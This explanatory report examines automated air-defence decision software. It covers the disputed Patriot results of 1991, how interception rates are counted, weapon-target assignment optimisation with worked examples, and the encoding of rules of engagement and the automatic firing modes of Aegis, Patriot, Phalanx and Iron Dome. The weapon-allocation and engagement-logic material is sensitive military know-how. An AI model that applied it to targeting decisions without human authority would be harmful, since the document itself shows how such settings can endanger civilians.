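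*Autonomous Correction of Course of Action* (Hershey, Sica and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the American arms maker Raytheon, describes software that estimates a mission's chance of success while the mission is under way. The software arranges possible operations in a tree, gives each one a success probability and a confidence interval, and combines these along each branch. If the probability falls too low or the interval becomes too wide, the software can change the plan. It can also switch to part of another plan after an unexpected event, such as the loss of a vehicle or the arrival of a new enemy unit. It then displays the new commands to staff or transmits them directly to the units.

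The combined interval depends on whether the estimates share errors. Suppose each of the three probabilities above has a standard deviation of 0.05. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate of 0.61 has a standard deviation of about 0.06. If all three come from the same optimistic simulator, the standard deviation is about 0.11. A rule that keeps a plan only if the estimate minus two standard deviations is above 0.45 would keep this plan in the first case and drop it in the second. Software that wrongly assumes independence would therefore keep a plan that its rule should reject.

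A patent application does not have to show that the predictions it describes come true. Testing them would be harder than testing a missile, because a long plan may never be carried out the same way twice.

### The dispute over Patriot in 1991

The Gulf War was the first combat use of ballistic missile defence. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, estimate that Patriot engaged about 44 Iraqi missiles, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. The missiles were a lengthened version of the Soviet Scud. An engagement meant firing one or more Patriots at a Scud, so most of the Patriots could miss even if every engagement succeeded.

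During the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf claimed 33 Patriot successes out of 33 and President George H. W. Bush claimed 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*. The Army's official success rate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% two months later. Two outside assessments competed with the Army's later claims. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) was a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), by Lewis and Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyzed television footage.

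| Assessment | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Army project manager, February 1992 | About 70% | Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or diverted it from the protected area |
| Army, April 1992 | 59%, or about 26 of 44 | 22 destroyed or disabled warheads, plus 4 that Patriot deflected or that exploded weakly |
| Army, high-confidence cases only | 25%, or about 11 of 44 | Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead |
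| GAO, September 1992 | 9%, or about 4 of 44 | Strong evidence that Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead |
| Lewis and Postol | None in 29 engagements | Patriot destroyed the warhead |

The records behind the Army's claims were poor. Patriot units did not routinely use recording equipment, apparently for fear that it would cause malfunctions. Davis told Congress on behalf of GAO that the evidence did not support the 70% figure (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992). One of the figure's two main sources was a spreadsheet based on telephone calls. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles. The other, a draft laboratory report, assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any. The report also included a photograph of a fuel tank misidentified as a disabled warhead.

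Patriot's own kill records were also unreliable. Its computer recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the target's predicted position. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the Army acknowledged that the computer could record one at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. The committee also found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched had been aimed at debris or false targets. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up or failed to explode, so when an engaged Scud did the same, it was weak evidence that Patriot had hit it.

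Lewis and Postol could not measure exact miss distances from the footage, so they used the Scud's movement between frames as a scale. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud at the usual interception height moved about 70 metres between frames. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the explosion appeared at least three times that distance from the warhead, far beyond the 5 to 10 metres or so within which Patriot had to explode to be effective. Of 32 attempts, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the warhead, so they looked for later evidence, such as a flash on the ground. Including engagements with less complete footage, they counted 28 failures and one case that they could not score because the Scud may have landed outside the defended area.

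Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified at the committee's 1992 hearing, objected that ordinary video would make a hit look like a miss, because the Scud would have moved past the explosion by the time the camera took its next frame. Sullivan and colleagues, a group of physicists that grew out of an American Physical Society panel, agreed that this happens but found that it could not explain misses several times larger than the distance a Scud travels between frames. Zimmerman also suggested that the ground flashes might be burning fuel or the impact of a dead warhead, and that the bright object might be part of the missile's body. The physicists replied that the object fell at the speed expected of a warhead, whereas an empty fuel tank would have taken several times as long to reach the ground. They added that almost every warhead that landed intact must have exploded, since the Army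 had recovered only three duds from the Scuds that Patriot engaged.

According to the committee, many of the Scuds that the Army counted as destroyed had landed in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated areas. Scuds landing there could have done little damage even if Patriot had missed them. This weakens the argument of another witness, Charles Zraket, that Patriot must have worked because so many Scuds had caused so little devastation.

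Supporters of Patriot also disputed the definition of success. *Response to Science & Global Security Article* argued that the criteria used by two critics, Postol and Lewis, virtually guaranteed a finding of complete failure. The criteria mattered in at least one engagement, in which a Scud landed without exploding after an apparent hit. The Army credited Patriot with disabling the Scud. Postol and Lewis scored the engagement as a failure because they thought that fragments able to reach the fuse would have set off the explosive on the way.

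A few changes of that kind would not be enough to support the Army's 59% success rate, which allows for only 18 failures in 44 engagements. Lewis and Postol counted at least 26 failures, even after removing possible duplicates. When Sullivan and colleagues kept only the cases with a ground flash or extensive damage, 19 failures remained. The Army's total could be even nearly right only if almost all the remaining engagements succeeded.

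The physicists had not measured the videos themselves or seen the Army's classified scores, and one of the six had reservations about identifying the bright object as the warhead. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to combine the two sets of data in a study, but the Pentagon declined, saying that another review would add little. Still, the evidence for a very low success rate is strong, though it is weaker for a rate of exactly zero. Even if the 28 failures were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, close to GAO's 9%. Israeli officials, who had collected evidence on the ground more quickly than the Americans, credited Patriot with destroying at most one or two warheads over Israel.

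Today's Patriot has different interceptors and software, so we can infer little about it from this result. The result is more relevant to deciding who should do the scoring. The Army's Patriot office and Raytheon, the system's main contractor, had carried out the official studies, and Sullivan and colleagues concluded that both had too much at stake to be the only judges.

### What a recent interception rate counts

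After Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the Israeli military said that it and its partners had intercepted 99% of them. This claim is far more plausible than the Army's 96% in 1991, because it would have been hard to hide the damage if much of such a large attack had got through. But the figure covers the whole defence, including fighter aircraft and several kinds of interceptor, so we cannot infer from it the chance that a single shot from any one weapon succeeds (p). A 99% success rate would require a p of 0.9 if defenders fired two independent shots at every target, but only about 0.78 if they fired three.

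The figure also combines slow drones with ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop. Suppose a defence stops all 170 drones in an attack but only 20 of 30 missiles. Its success rate is 95% overall but 67% against missiles. If the next attack consisted entirely of missiles, the 95% figure would greatly overstate the share it was likely to stop.

The success rate also depends on which missiles are counted. Defenders often ignore a missile that is heading for empty land. If an enemy fires 100 missiles, 40 of them head for empty land, and the defence stops 54 of the other 60, it has intercepted 90% of the missiles it engaged and 54% of those launched. In total, 94% of the missiles failed to hit a defended place. The 90% figure is the most useful for the system's next decision, provided that someone has checked the 54 successes and that the next attack is similar.

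## How does it choose between weapons, countermeasures and reconnaissance?

Once the system has ranked the threats and estimated each weapon's chance of stopping each one, it has to divide a limited number of weapons among them. The best weapon shouldn't always go to the most dangerous threat, because it may be needed more against another. Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and the American economist Alan Manne posed it in *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958).

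### The assignment problem

Suppose two threats are approaching the air base. T1 has a threat value of 10 and T2 has a value of 8. The base has two weapons, W1 and W2, with one shot each. W1 has a kill probability of 0.8 against T1 and 0.7 against T2. W2 has a kill probability of 0.7 against T1 and 0.2 against T2. To score a plan, the system multiplies each threat's value by the probability that the threat survives, then adds the results. A lower total is better.

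| Plan | Expected value of T1 surviving | Expected value of T2 surviving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 to T1, W2 to T2 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 8.4 |
| W1 to T2, W2 to T1 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Both to T1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Both to T2 | 10 | 8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.9 | 11.9 |

A program that picks the best single pairing first sends W1 against T1, because that removes 8 points, more than any other pairing. W2 must then take T2, where it is nearly useless, and 8.4 points survive. The best joint plan sends W1 against T2 and W2 against T1. The chance of stopping T1 is slightly lower, but only 5.4 points survive in total.

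In general, the system looks for the plan that minimises

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of threat j, pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i assigned to it. Πᵢ means "multiply over all weapon types", which gives the threat's chance of surviving every shot, and Σⱼ means "add over all threats". Each xᵢⱼ must be a whole number, and the plan can't use more weapons of any type than the base has. The multiplication assumes that shots fail independently, which they often don't.

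### Exact answers, shortcuts and learned methods

A computer can easily score every plan when there are two weapons. With 20 different weapons and 20 threats, there are 20^20 plans, or about 10^26, and checking a billion a second would take more than three billion years.

In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a Bell Labs paper on a proposed American missile defence, cites this proof as the reason for using heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually find a good plan without guaranteeing the best one. In *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (1990), Hosein and Athans thought that the properties of a closely related problem ruled out any hope of an efficient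 exact method.

That was too pessimistic for practical purposes, because the proof concerns the worst cases. A program may still solve typical ones quickly by discarding whole groups of plans at once. Suppose it has found the plan that leaves 5.4 points and is considering all plans that send W1 against T1. It assumes that W2 can fire at both threats with its single shot, which is better than anything W2 can do. Even then, 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.0 points would survive. That is more than 5.4, so the program can drop the whole group.

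This approach is called branch and bound. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) reported that no earlier exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets, and used branch and bound to solve cases with up to 80 of each. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) added a technique that brings in candidate assignments only when they could improve the plan. The paper reports that this method scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and that it solves exactly, in seconds, problems that used to take hours.

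Heuristics are still useful when an answer is needed even faster or the real problem has complications that the formula leaves out. The simplest is the greedy rule from the example, which repeatedly picks the best remaining pairing. It finds the best plan if all the weapons are identical, but may not when they differ. A program can then try to improve the greedy plan by changing it. In the example, moving either weapon by itself makes the plan worse (8.6 or 11.9 instead of 8.4), so a program that tries one move at a time gets stuck. Swapping the two weapons gives 5.4. Ahuja and colleagues' heuristic searches for exchanges like this among many weapons at once, and it found almost optimal plans for 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds.

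Evolutionary methods keep a population of plans, combine parts of the better ones and add random changes. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) runs such a method on graphics processors and uses weapon assignment as a test case because that problem typically needs an answer within a few seconds.

A learned method does most of its computing beforehand, by training on examples or simulated battles, so it may be able to propose a plan almost immediately. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model to assign interceptors as a battle develops. However, learned methods can produce plans that look reasonable but are poor, especially in an attack unlike those in the training data.

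The bounds from exact methods can be used to check a plan from any source. If a learned program proposes a plan that leaves 5.6 points, and a separate calculation proves that no plan can leave less than 5.3, the plan is within 0.3 points of the best. According to Ahuja and colleagues, nobody before 2003 had estimates of how good the heuristic plans were.

These comparisons assume that the stated kill probabilities are correct. If W1's true chance against T2 is 0.2 rather than 0.7, the supposedly best plan leaves 9.4 points, while the greedy plan leaves only 8.4. Kill probabilities are so uncertain in war that estimating them reasonably well probably matters much more than getting the last 1% of optimality.

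### Holding shots back

The formula so far assumes that the base fires everything at once. If there is time, the base can fire some shots, check the results and aim the rest accordingly, a tactic known as shoot-look-shoot.

Take two attackers and four missiles, each with a p of 0.7. Firing two at each attacker stops both with probability 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. Alternatively, the base fires one at each and looks. It then sends the other two missiles against whatever is left. This stops both attackers with probability

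0.49 + 0.42 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.49 ≈ 0.92

where 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09 are the chances that none, one or both of the attackers survive the first round. Nearly half the time, the base also has two missiles to spare.

The gain from firing in two stages can be much larger in a big attack. In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Hosein and Athans consider ten equally valuable places with ten missiles aimed at each. Any missile that gets through destroys its target. The defence has 200 interceptors, each with a 0.6 chance of destroying the missile it is fired at. If it has to fire them all at once and spreads them evenly, fewer than two places survive on average. Abandoning five places and firing four interceptors at each missile aimed at the other five saves an average of 3.9. If the defence can fire in two stages, with 100 interceptors in the first, it can defend all ten places and save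 at least 7.1 on average.

These figures apply only if the defence can tell which attacking missiles it has hit. If the four-missile base mistakes one miss in five for a kill, and so doesn't fire again at that attacker, its chance of stopping both attackers falls from 0.92 to 0.82. That is slightly lower than if it had fired everything at once. The Patriot records of 1991 showed that such mistakes can happen.

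The defence also has to decide how to divide its shots among the threats. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied a model in which a commander has a fixed number of shots per round, sees the results only after the round ends, and faces some threats that are harder to stop than others. They compared simple rules with the best possible policy for three goals: clearing the attack quickly, clearing it by a deadline, and wasting few shots. They proved that the simplest rule, splitting the shots evenly among the surviving threats, is optimal for all three goals if the threats are equally hard to stop or if there are only two shots per round. In numerical tests with threats of differing difficulty, greedy rules designed for each goal came close to the best policy.

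The even split doesn't use kill probabilities, which is useful when those probabilities are in doubt. But the model assumes that the commander must fire every available shot in every round, so commanders can't use it to decide when to save a shot for a later attack.

Saving a shot makes sense when a more dangerous attacker may arrive before new supplies do. Suppose the base has one missile left, with a p of 0.7 against any target, and a drone with a value of 3 approaches. Firing removes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points on average. If there is a 50% chance that a threat with a value of 10 will follow, keeping the missile is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 3.5 points, so the base should let the drone through or stop it some other way. The two choices are equally good when that chance is 30%. The original formula has no term for later attackers and gives an unused missile no value, so a program that follows it will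 always fire its last missile at the drone.

### Countermeasures

A jamming signal can reach several enemy radars at once, and it may help some of them. Osner and du Plessis note in *Threat Evaluation and Jamming Allocation* that a signal effective against one threat can make the jamming aircraft or ship easier for another to find, and that two signals can strengthen or weaken each other. A program that treats a jammer or a decoy as one more weapon, with its own chance of defeating each threat, would miss important differences like these.

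Their program therefore scores combinations of jamming actions. They tested it on a simulated mission in which a craft with two jammers crosses an area with ten threats. Each jammer can use five techniques against any of ten threat types, so it has 50 settings. Two jammers have 2,500 possible pairs of settings, few enough for the program to check every pair at each step. The craft survived the mission. However, Osner and du Plessis chose the strength of each effect by judgement and assumed perfect sensors, so the test shows that the calculation is practical but not how well the program would work in war.

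Countermeasures can also interfere with the defenders' own equipment. A jammer may transmit on a frequency that a friendly radar uses, and a decoy cloud may hide an attacker from the people trying to shoot it down. Suppose the base's jammer has a 0.5 chance of defeating a missile, and launcher A has a 0.7 chance. If the two don't affect each other, using both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. If the jamming disturbs the launcher's radar and cuts the launcher's chance to 0.3, using both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, which is lower than the launcher's 0.7 alone. The standard formula would still give 0.85, because it multiplies the chances of failure each has when used alone. To choose correctly, the program needs a separate estimate for the pair or a rule against using them together.

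Aircraft also carry a limited number of decoys. In *Decision Support System for Fighter Pilots*, a 2007 thesis on a planned aid for pilots, Randleff points out that an aircraft that releases more than it needs against one missile may have none left for the next. He built a mathematical model to balance using decoys now against saving them for later. Solving it exactly took too long for a pilot who needs advice within a fraction of a second, so he used simulated annealing, a heuristic that makes random changes to a plan. At first it accepts some changes that make the plan worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a plan that is only better than similar ones.

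### When a second look is worth the delay

A reconnaissance drone or radar is useful because it improves later decisions, but it doesn't stop an attacker itself, so the assignment formula gives it a value of zero. Software has been directing sensors for decades. *Advanced Sensor Exploitation* (Antonik and Converse, 1986) describes a US Air Force testbed that could cue sensors to change mode or watch a chosen area. The testbed also divided a simulated battlefield into squares five kilometres across and coloured them by activity, to help staff decide where to concentrate intelligence gathering.

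Whether a second check is worth the delay depends on what the system would do after each possible result. The tracks flagged by the classifier described earlier are hostile only 32.4% of the time, and a second check raises this to 81% or lowers it to 5%. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for letting a hostile aircraft through and 10 for shooting down a harmless one, and the base can fire two shots with a combined success chance of 0.91. Firing at once then has an expected penalty of 10 × (0.324 × 0.09 + 0.676 × 0.91), or about 6.4 points.

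| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Fire at once | 6.4 |
| Don't fire | 3.2 |
| Look first, then fire two shots if the check finds "hostile" | 1.2 |
| Look first, but with time for only one shot afterwards | 1.7 |
| Look first, but too late to fire | 3.2 |

The look is well worth taking even if it leaves the base with one shot instead of two. If the answer arrives too late for any shot, it doesn't help with this decision, though the picture may help with the next one.

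A drone's check can also be useless even when it is quick. If the penalty for shooting down a harmless aircraft is set at 100 points, the base needs to be about 91% sure that an aircraft is hostile before firing. A check that can raise the probability only to 81% won't change the decision, so the drone would be better used elsewhere. Two independent checks might still be worthwhile, since together they could raise the probability above 91%.

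### Steinberg's aircraft

Weapons, countermeasures and sensors are hard to compare because they do such different things. One way to compare them is by how each would affect the attacker's next step. *An Expert System For Multispectral Threat Assessment And Response* (Steinberg, 1987) proposed an automatic system to manage a combat aircraft's self-defence, which would coordinate the aircraft's sensors, weapons and countermeasures with its flight plan.

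Steinberg's system represents each engagement as a series of states. For example, an enemy missile battery might find the aircraft, track it, launch a missile and hit it. Each state has signs that the aircraft's sensors can observe, such as a change in the battery's radar signal, so the system can estimate which state the battery is in and predict when it will reach the next one. The system then chooses a response that keeps the battery from reaching the next state or pushes it back to a less dangerous one.

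Suppose a missile battery is tracking an aircraft and the system expects a launch in 20 seconds. Jamming or turning behind a hill might break the track, and a missile might destroy the battery's radar. The system can compare these options by how likely each is to prevent the launch and what each would use up. It may also have time to confirm that the battery is real. If the turn takes 10 seconds, the aircraft can wait for a sensor check that takes 5 seconds, but it has to turn without confirmation if the check takes 15.

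The planner needs to include the flight plan because a manoeuvre affects everything else. The turn behind the hill may hide the aircraft from the battery, but also the battery from the aircraft's sensors. A planner that assigns each resource separately could easily order the sensor to watch the battery while sending the aircraft where the hill blocks the sensor's view. The hard part is supplying the states and timings, since the system predicts the wrong next step if the enemy's equipment works differently from the model. Osner and du Plessis also model threats as moving through stages, from search to guidance, and rely on average times that the user enters.

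### From plan to orders

The system may show its plan to an operator, as in the air defences studied in *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework* (Truter, 2016), or it may send the orders itself. In both cases, a person or machine has to turn an assignment such as "launcher A against the unknown object" into a timed set of instructions.

The object is four minutes from the air base. Suppose launcher A can first reach it in 80 seconds and the drone can send a picture in 60. Under the schedule, the drone leaves now, launcher A starts tracking the object, and the firing time is set for 80 seconds from now. Launcher B stays free in case the first shot misses.

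Before sending the orders, the system checks them for conflicts with each other. The missile's path might cross the drone's, or the jammer might transmit on the same frequency as launcher A's radar. It also has to check that the launcher has a missile, that nobody else is already engaging the object, and that the base has permission to fire.

A launcher may have information that the planner lacks. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) proposes a method in which the program offers a threat to the most suitable weapon, which can accept or refuse it. If the weapon refuses, the program offers the threat to the next most suitable weapon. Each weapon can have at most two threats, one locked and one waiting.

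Each message has to identify the target, usually by its track number. If two computers use the same number for different objects, the launcher may prepare to fire at the wrong one. The launcher's acknowledgement should therefore repeat the target's position as well as its number.

If launcher A doesn't acknowledge an order to fire, the system has no way to determine whether the order or the reply was lost. If it reassigns the target to launcher B and launcher A did receive the order, both fire and the base wastes a missile. If it waits and launcher A never received the order, neither fires. Further acknowledgements reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because the last message could always be lost.

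Cancelling a launch is more serious. If the drone's picture arrives after 60 seconds and shows an airliner, the system has 20 seconds to stop launcher A. If the launcher fires unless it receives a cancellation, a broken radio link could result in it shooting down the airliner. If it needs a fresh confirmation just before firing, the same broken link would prevent it from firing, which could be disastrous if the object were a bomber. The designers must choose between these risks in advance. After launch, a cancellation works only if the crew can still destroy the missile or steer it away.

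The plan also has to change as new threats appear or shots miss. *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment*, a US naval thesis, describes a planner that runs on an ordinary laptop and could update its recommendations continuously. But changing the plan every second may be worse than keeping a mediocre one. If launcher A needs ten seconds to turn towards a new target, and the planner keeps switching between two targets of nearly equal value, the launcher may never fire. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* describes dynamic schemes that reassign interceptors only at set moments. Another solution is to switch only when the new plan is better by some minimum amount.

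### The values behind the plan

Each of the best plans above depends on numbers that people chose. If someone lowers T2's value from 8 to 3, the plan that was best before leaves 3.9 points, while sending both weapons against T1 leaves 3.6. The program therefore no longer fires at T2, although neither the threats nor the weapons have changed.

The choice of goal matters as much as the numbers. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) lists earlier work that aimed to destroy as many targets as possible, to protect the defenders' assets or to keep down the cost of weapons. Hosein and Athans (1990) compare assigning values to the attackers with assigning values to the places under attack. Valuing the places often leads to a preferential defence, which abandons some places so that others have a good chance of surviving. This approach also requires the defence to know where each attacker is heading.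 Their examples of assets include harbours, command posts and population centres, all valued on one scale, so somebody has to decide how much a town is worth compared with a harbour.

Even the price of a missile affects the choice only if someone includes it in the model. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) makes reducing the cost of firing a second goal, alongside stopping the targets. The program can then list the plans that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other, but a person still has to pick one.

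The program handles harm to civilians in the same way. Suppose W1 would intercept T2 over a town, and the commander puts the expected harm from falling wreckage at 4 points. The first plan's total rises from 5.4 to 9.4, so the plan that leaves 8.4 becomes the best. If nobody enters the 4 points, the program recommends the first plan despite the town.

The omission also affects reconnaissance. In the second-look example, the program lost 10 points for shooting down a harmless aircraft. Without that penalty, it would fire even at a track with a 5% chance of being hostile, provided it had missiles to spare. The drone's report could never change the decision, so waiting for it would have no benefit.

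A high enough threat value can outweigh any penalty the formula assigns to civilian harm. The alternative is a hard limit. Ahuja and colleagues mention limits on how many weapons a plan may send against a target, and a limit of zero would forbid an engagement whatever its score. But a limit still depends on the track's label. If the system has labelled an airliner hostile, the formula counts its destruction as a success.

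## How are rules of engagement turned into machine settings?

Many of the hard limits on an air defence planner come from rules of engagement, which commanders write for people. Before software can apply these rules, somebody has to turn phrases such as "hostile intent" into distances, speeds and yes-or-no checks.

### What the rules contain

The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) summarises the American standing rules, which are largely secret. They allow self-defence against a hostile act, such as an attack on US forces, or against demonstrated hostile intent, such as a threat of imminent force. "Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate. Once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, US units may also attack its members without waiting for threatening behaviour, unless those members are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. When a force has been declared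 hostile, the software needs to identify whose aircraft it has detected. Otherwise it needs to work out what the aircraft is about to do, which is much harder.

Rules often also require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate target. Other rules limit where forces may go, which weapons they may use and who may authorise that use. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a menu of sample rules that any country can adapt. It includes rules on jamming, aerial reconnaissance and the use of sensors, so rules of engagement can govern all three kinds of unit that receive the system's orders. Some sample rules contain the word "SPECIFY" where staff fill in a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct, and these blanks are already close to machine settings. A senior commander can also retain a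 rule, so that nobody may use it until the commander activates it, perhaps for one area or a fixed period.

Rules of engagement differ from the law of war, the treaties and customs that limit how armed forces may fight. Cole and colleagues explain that the rules can never permit what the law forbids, such as attacks on civilians, but they may be stricter. For example, a government may tell its forces to accept less harm to civilians than the law would allow. Carswell warns in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* that even turning treaties into workable rules is difficult. Turning those rules into machine settings is a second translation, in which more of their meaning can be lost.

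A program also needs a default for cases that the rules don't cover. Under the Sanremo approach, a commander has no authority to take a measure that the rules don't mention, except in self-defence. The American standing rules instead generally let commanders use any available weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it. If the air base received a new jammer that no rule covered, software built on the first approach would leave it off, while software built on the second might switch it on.

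"Hostile intent" is harder to define because the people who use the phrase disagree about what it means. According to Gaston (2017), most European countries base self-defence on domestic law and typically take a very narrow view of it, which can limit how their soldiers respond to ambiguous threats. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) attributes many soldiers' and military lawyers' incomplete understanding of self-defence partly to imprecise definitions in the American rules. Any number a programmer chooses to represent hostile intent will favour one interpretation without resolving the disagreement.

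### Zones, corridors and weapon control orders

Geographic rules are the easiest to encode. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, describes software that compares a track with approved engagement zones. The software builds these zones from data on the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Staff can also set up protected corridors, where the system does not fire at aircraft that keep to an agreed height and speed. Other settings cover the target's speed and course.

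Hyer, Johnston and Roe write in *Combat System Effectiveness Modeling to Support the Development of Anti-Air Warfare Tactics* (1995) that it makes no sense to base a ship's doctrine on target characteristics that its systems can't physically measure. They list range, speed towards or away from the ship and intended direction as possible grounds for an engagement decision. This is sound engineering advice, but it encourages designers to replace the criteria in the rules of engagement with criteria that a radar can measure.

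Weapon control orders set how certain a target's identity must be before anyone fires. Suppose the base has 20 tracks, 8 labelled friendly, 10 unknown and 2 hostile.

| Order | Permitted targets | Tracks the base may fire at |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly | 12 |
| Weapons tight | Only tracks identified as hostile | 2 |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | None, unless one threatens the base or a superior orders fire |

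Changing the order from "tight" to "free" exposes ten more aircraft to attack without any new evidence about them. An aircraft that can't prove it is friendly because its transponder is broken is safe under "tight" unless someone labels it hostile, but it can be attacked under "free". U.S. Air Force doctrine lets the commander responsible for an area's air defence delegate authority over these orders down to the tactical level, so the person who changes the order may be quite junior.

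### Operating modes of four systems

The weapon control order determines which tracks the system may engage, and the operating mode determines whether a human must approve each engagement. Public sources describe the following arrangements for Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets.

| System | With human approval | In automatic mode | Human's power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
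| Aegis | Tracks targets and prepares engagements for the crew to authorise | Fires at tracks that meet conditions set by the crew | The crew can intervene |
| Patriot | Ranks targets and waits for the operator's command | Carries out the engagements itself | The operator can override any engagement decision |
| Phalanx | Waits for the crew's permission to fire | Searches, tracks and fires within preset limits | The crew can abort an attack if there is time |
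| Iron Dome | Warns an operator, who decides whether to fire | Reportedly completes the defence by itself | Public accounts give little detail |

Aegis crews control the software through what the US Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* calls doctrine statements, which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes several increasingly automated Aegis modes. Only the last, Auto-Special, lets the system fire without a human action for each engagement.

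Patriot can be set to engage targets automatically or to wait for the operator, according to the U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*. Another U.S. Army manual describes a separate choice between automatic and manual identification. If only identification is automatic, the operator approves a shot at a target that the computer has labelled. If both are automatic, the computer labels the target and engages it based on that label.

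The same command can have very different effects in different modes. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* explains that bringing a Patriot battery to "ready" in its automatic mode authorised it to fire at any active threat, which contributed to the downing of an American fighter in 2003. In semi-automatic mode, a human still had to approve each engagement.

*Meaning-less Human Control* quotes a British minister who told Parliament in 2014 that a human had to authorise weapons release even for defences such as Phalanx. The study also describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx can destroy incoming rockets within what a British military publication calls "very limited parameters". Both accounts can be true if switching on the automatic mode counts as authorisation, but then one human decision may cover many shots.

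There is less public evidence on Iron Dome. In 2012 Human Rights Watch described an operator who has to decide almost immediately whether to fire. Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, says that Iron Dome has a completely autonomous defensive mode, but gives no details. The two accounts could describe different modes, and neither shows which mode Israeli crews normally use.

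Automatic modes can also control countermeasures. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a separate ship defence system that can recommend an engagement to its operators. In automatic mode, the system instead fires weapons, jams, launches decoys or combines these responses.

### One rule as a checklist

The Navy training text *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control* uses a fictional exercise to show how an officer might infer hostile intent. The ship's receivers pick up the radar of an unfriendly country's attack aircraft. The aircraft keeps approaching, and as it nears its missile launch range, its radar switches from searching to tracking a single target. The officer concludes that the aircraft has shown hostile intent under the rules of engagement and authorises a missile launch.

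A program could detect each of these events, but the officer's conclusion is much more reasonable because the exercise begins with a diplomatic crisis, threats of war and a fleet already on alert. In a quiet month, the same radar change might be part of a training flight.

Suppose the air base has this rule: "Inside the defended zone, units may engage an aircraft that shows hostile intent towards the base, after a warning if time allows, unless expected civilian harm would be excessive." Its staff might turn the rule into six conditions that must all be met before a launcher fires.

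| Part of the rule | Condition in the software | Measurable, or a judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Defended zone | The track is within 40 km of the runway and outside every civil corridor | Measurable |
| Identity | Three coded challenges have brought no correct reply | Measurable, though the reason for the silence is not |
| Warning | The base has sent two radio warnings and the aircraft has not turned away | Measurable, except for whether the pilot heard them |
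| Hostile intent | The aircraft is flying straight at the runway, faster than 200 m/s, with a radar type that the enemy uses | A judgement, replaced by measurable signs |
| Civilian harm | The predicted wreckage would miss every town on the map | A judgement, replaced by a map check |
| Authority | The base commander has activated the rule for today | Measurable |

The settings lose some of the rule's meaning. They leave out "if time allows", so the system always waits for two warnings, even when a missile is seconds away. The civilian-harm condition has changed from a comparison to a map check. Under the law of war, expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The map check would block a shot that might hurt one person in a town, even if the aircraft were about to bomb thousands. It would also allow a shot over a crowded road that the map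 shows as open country.

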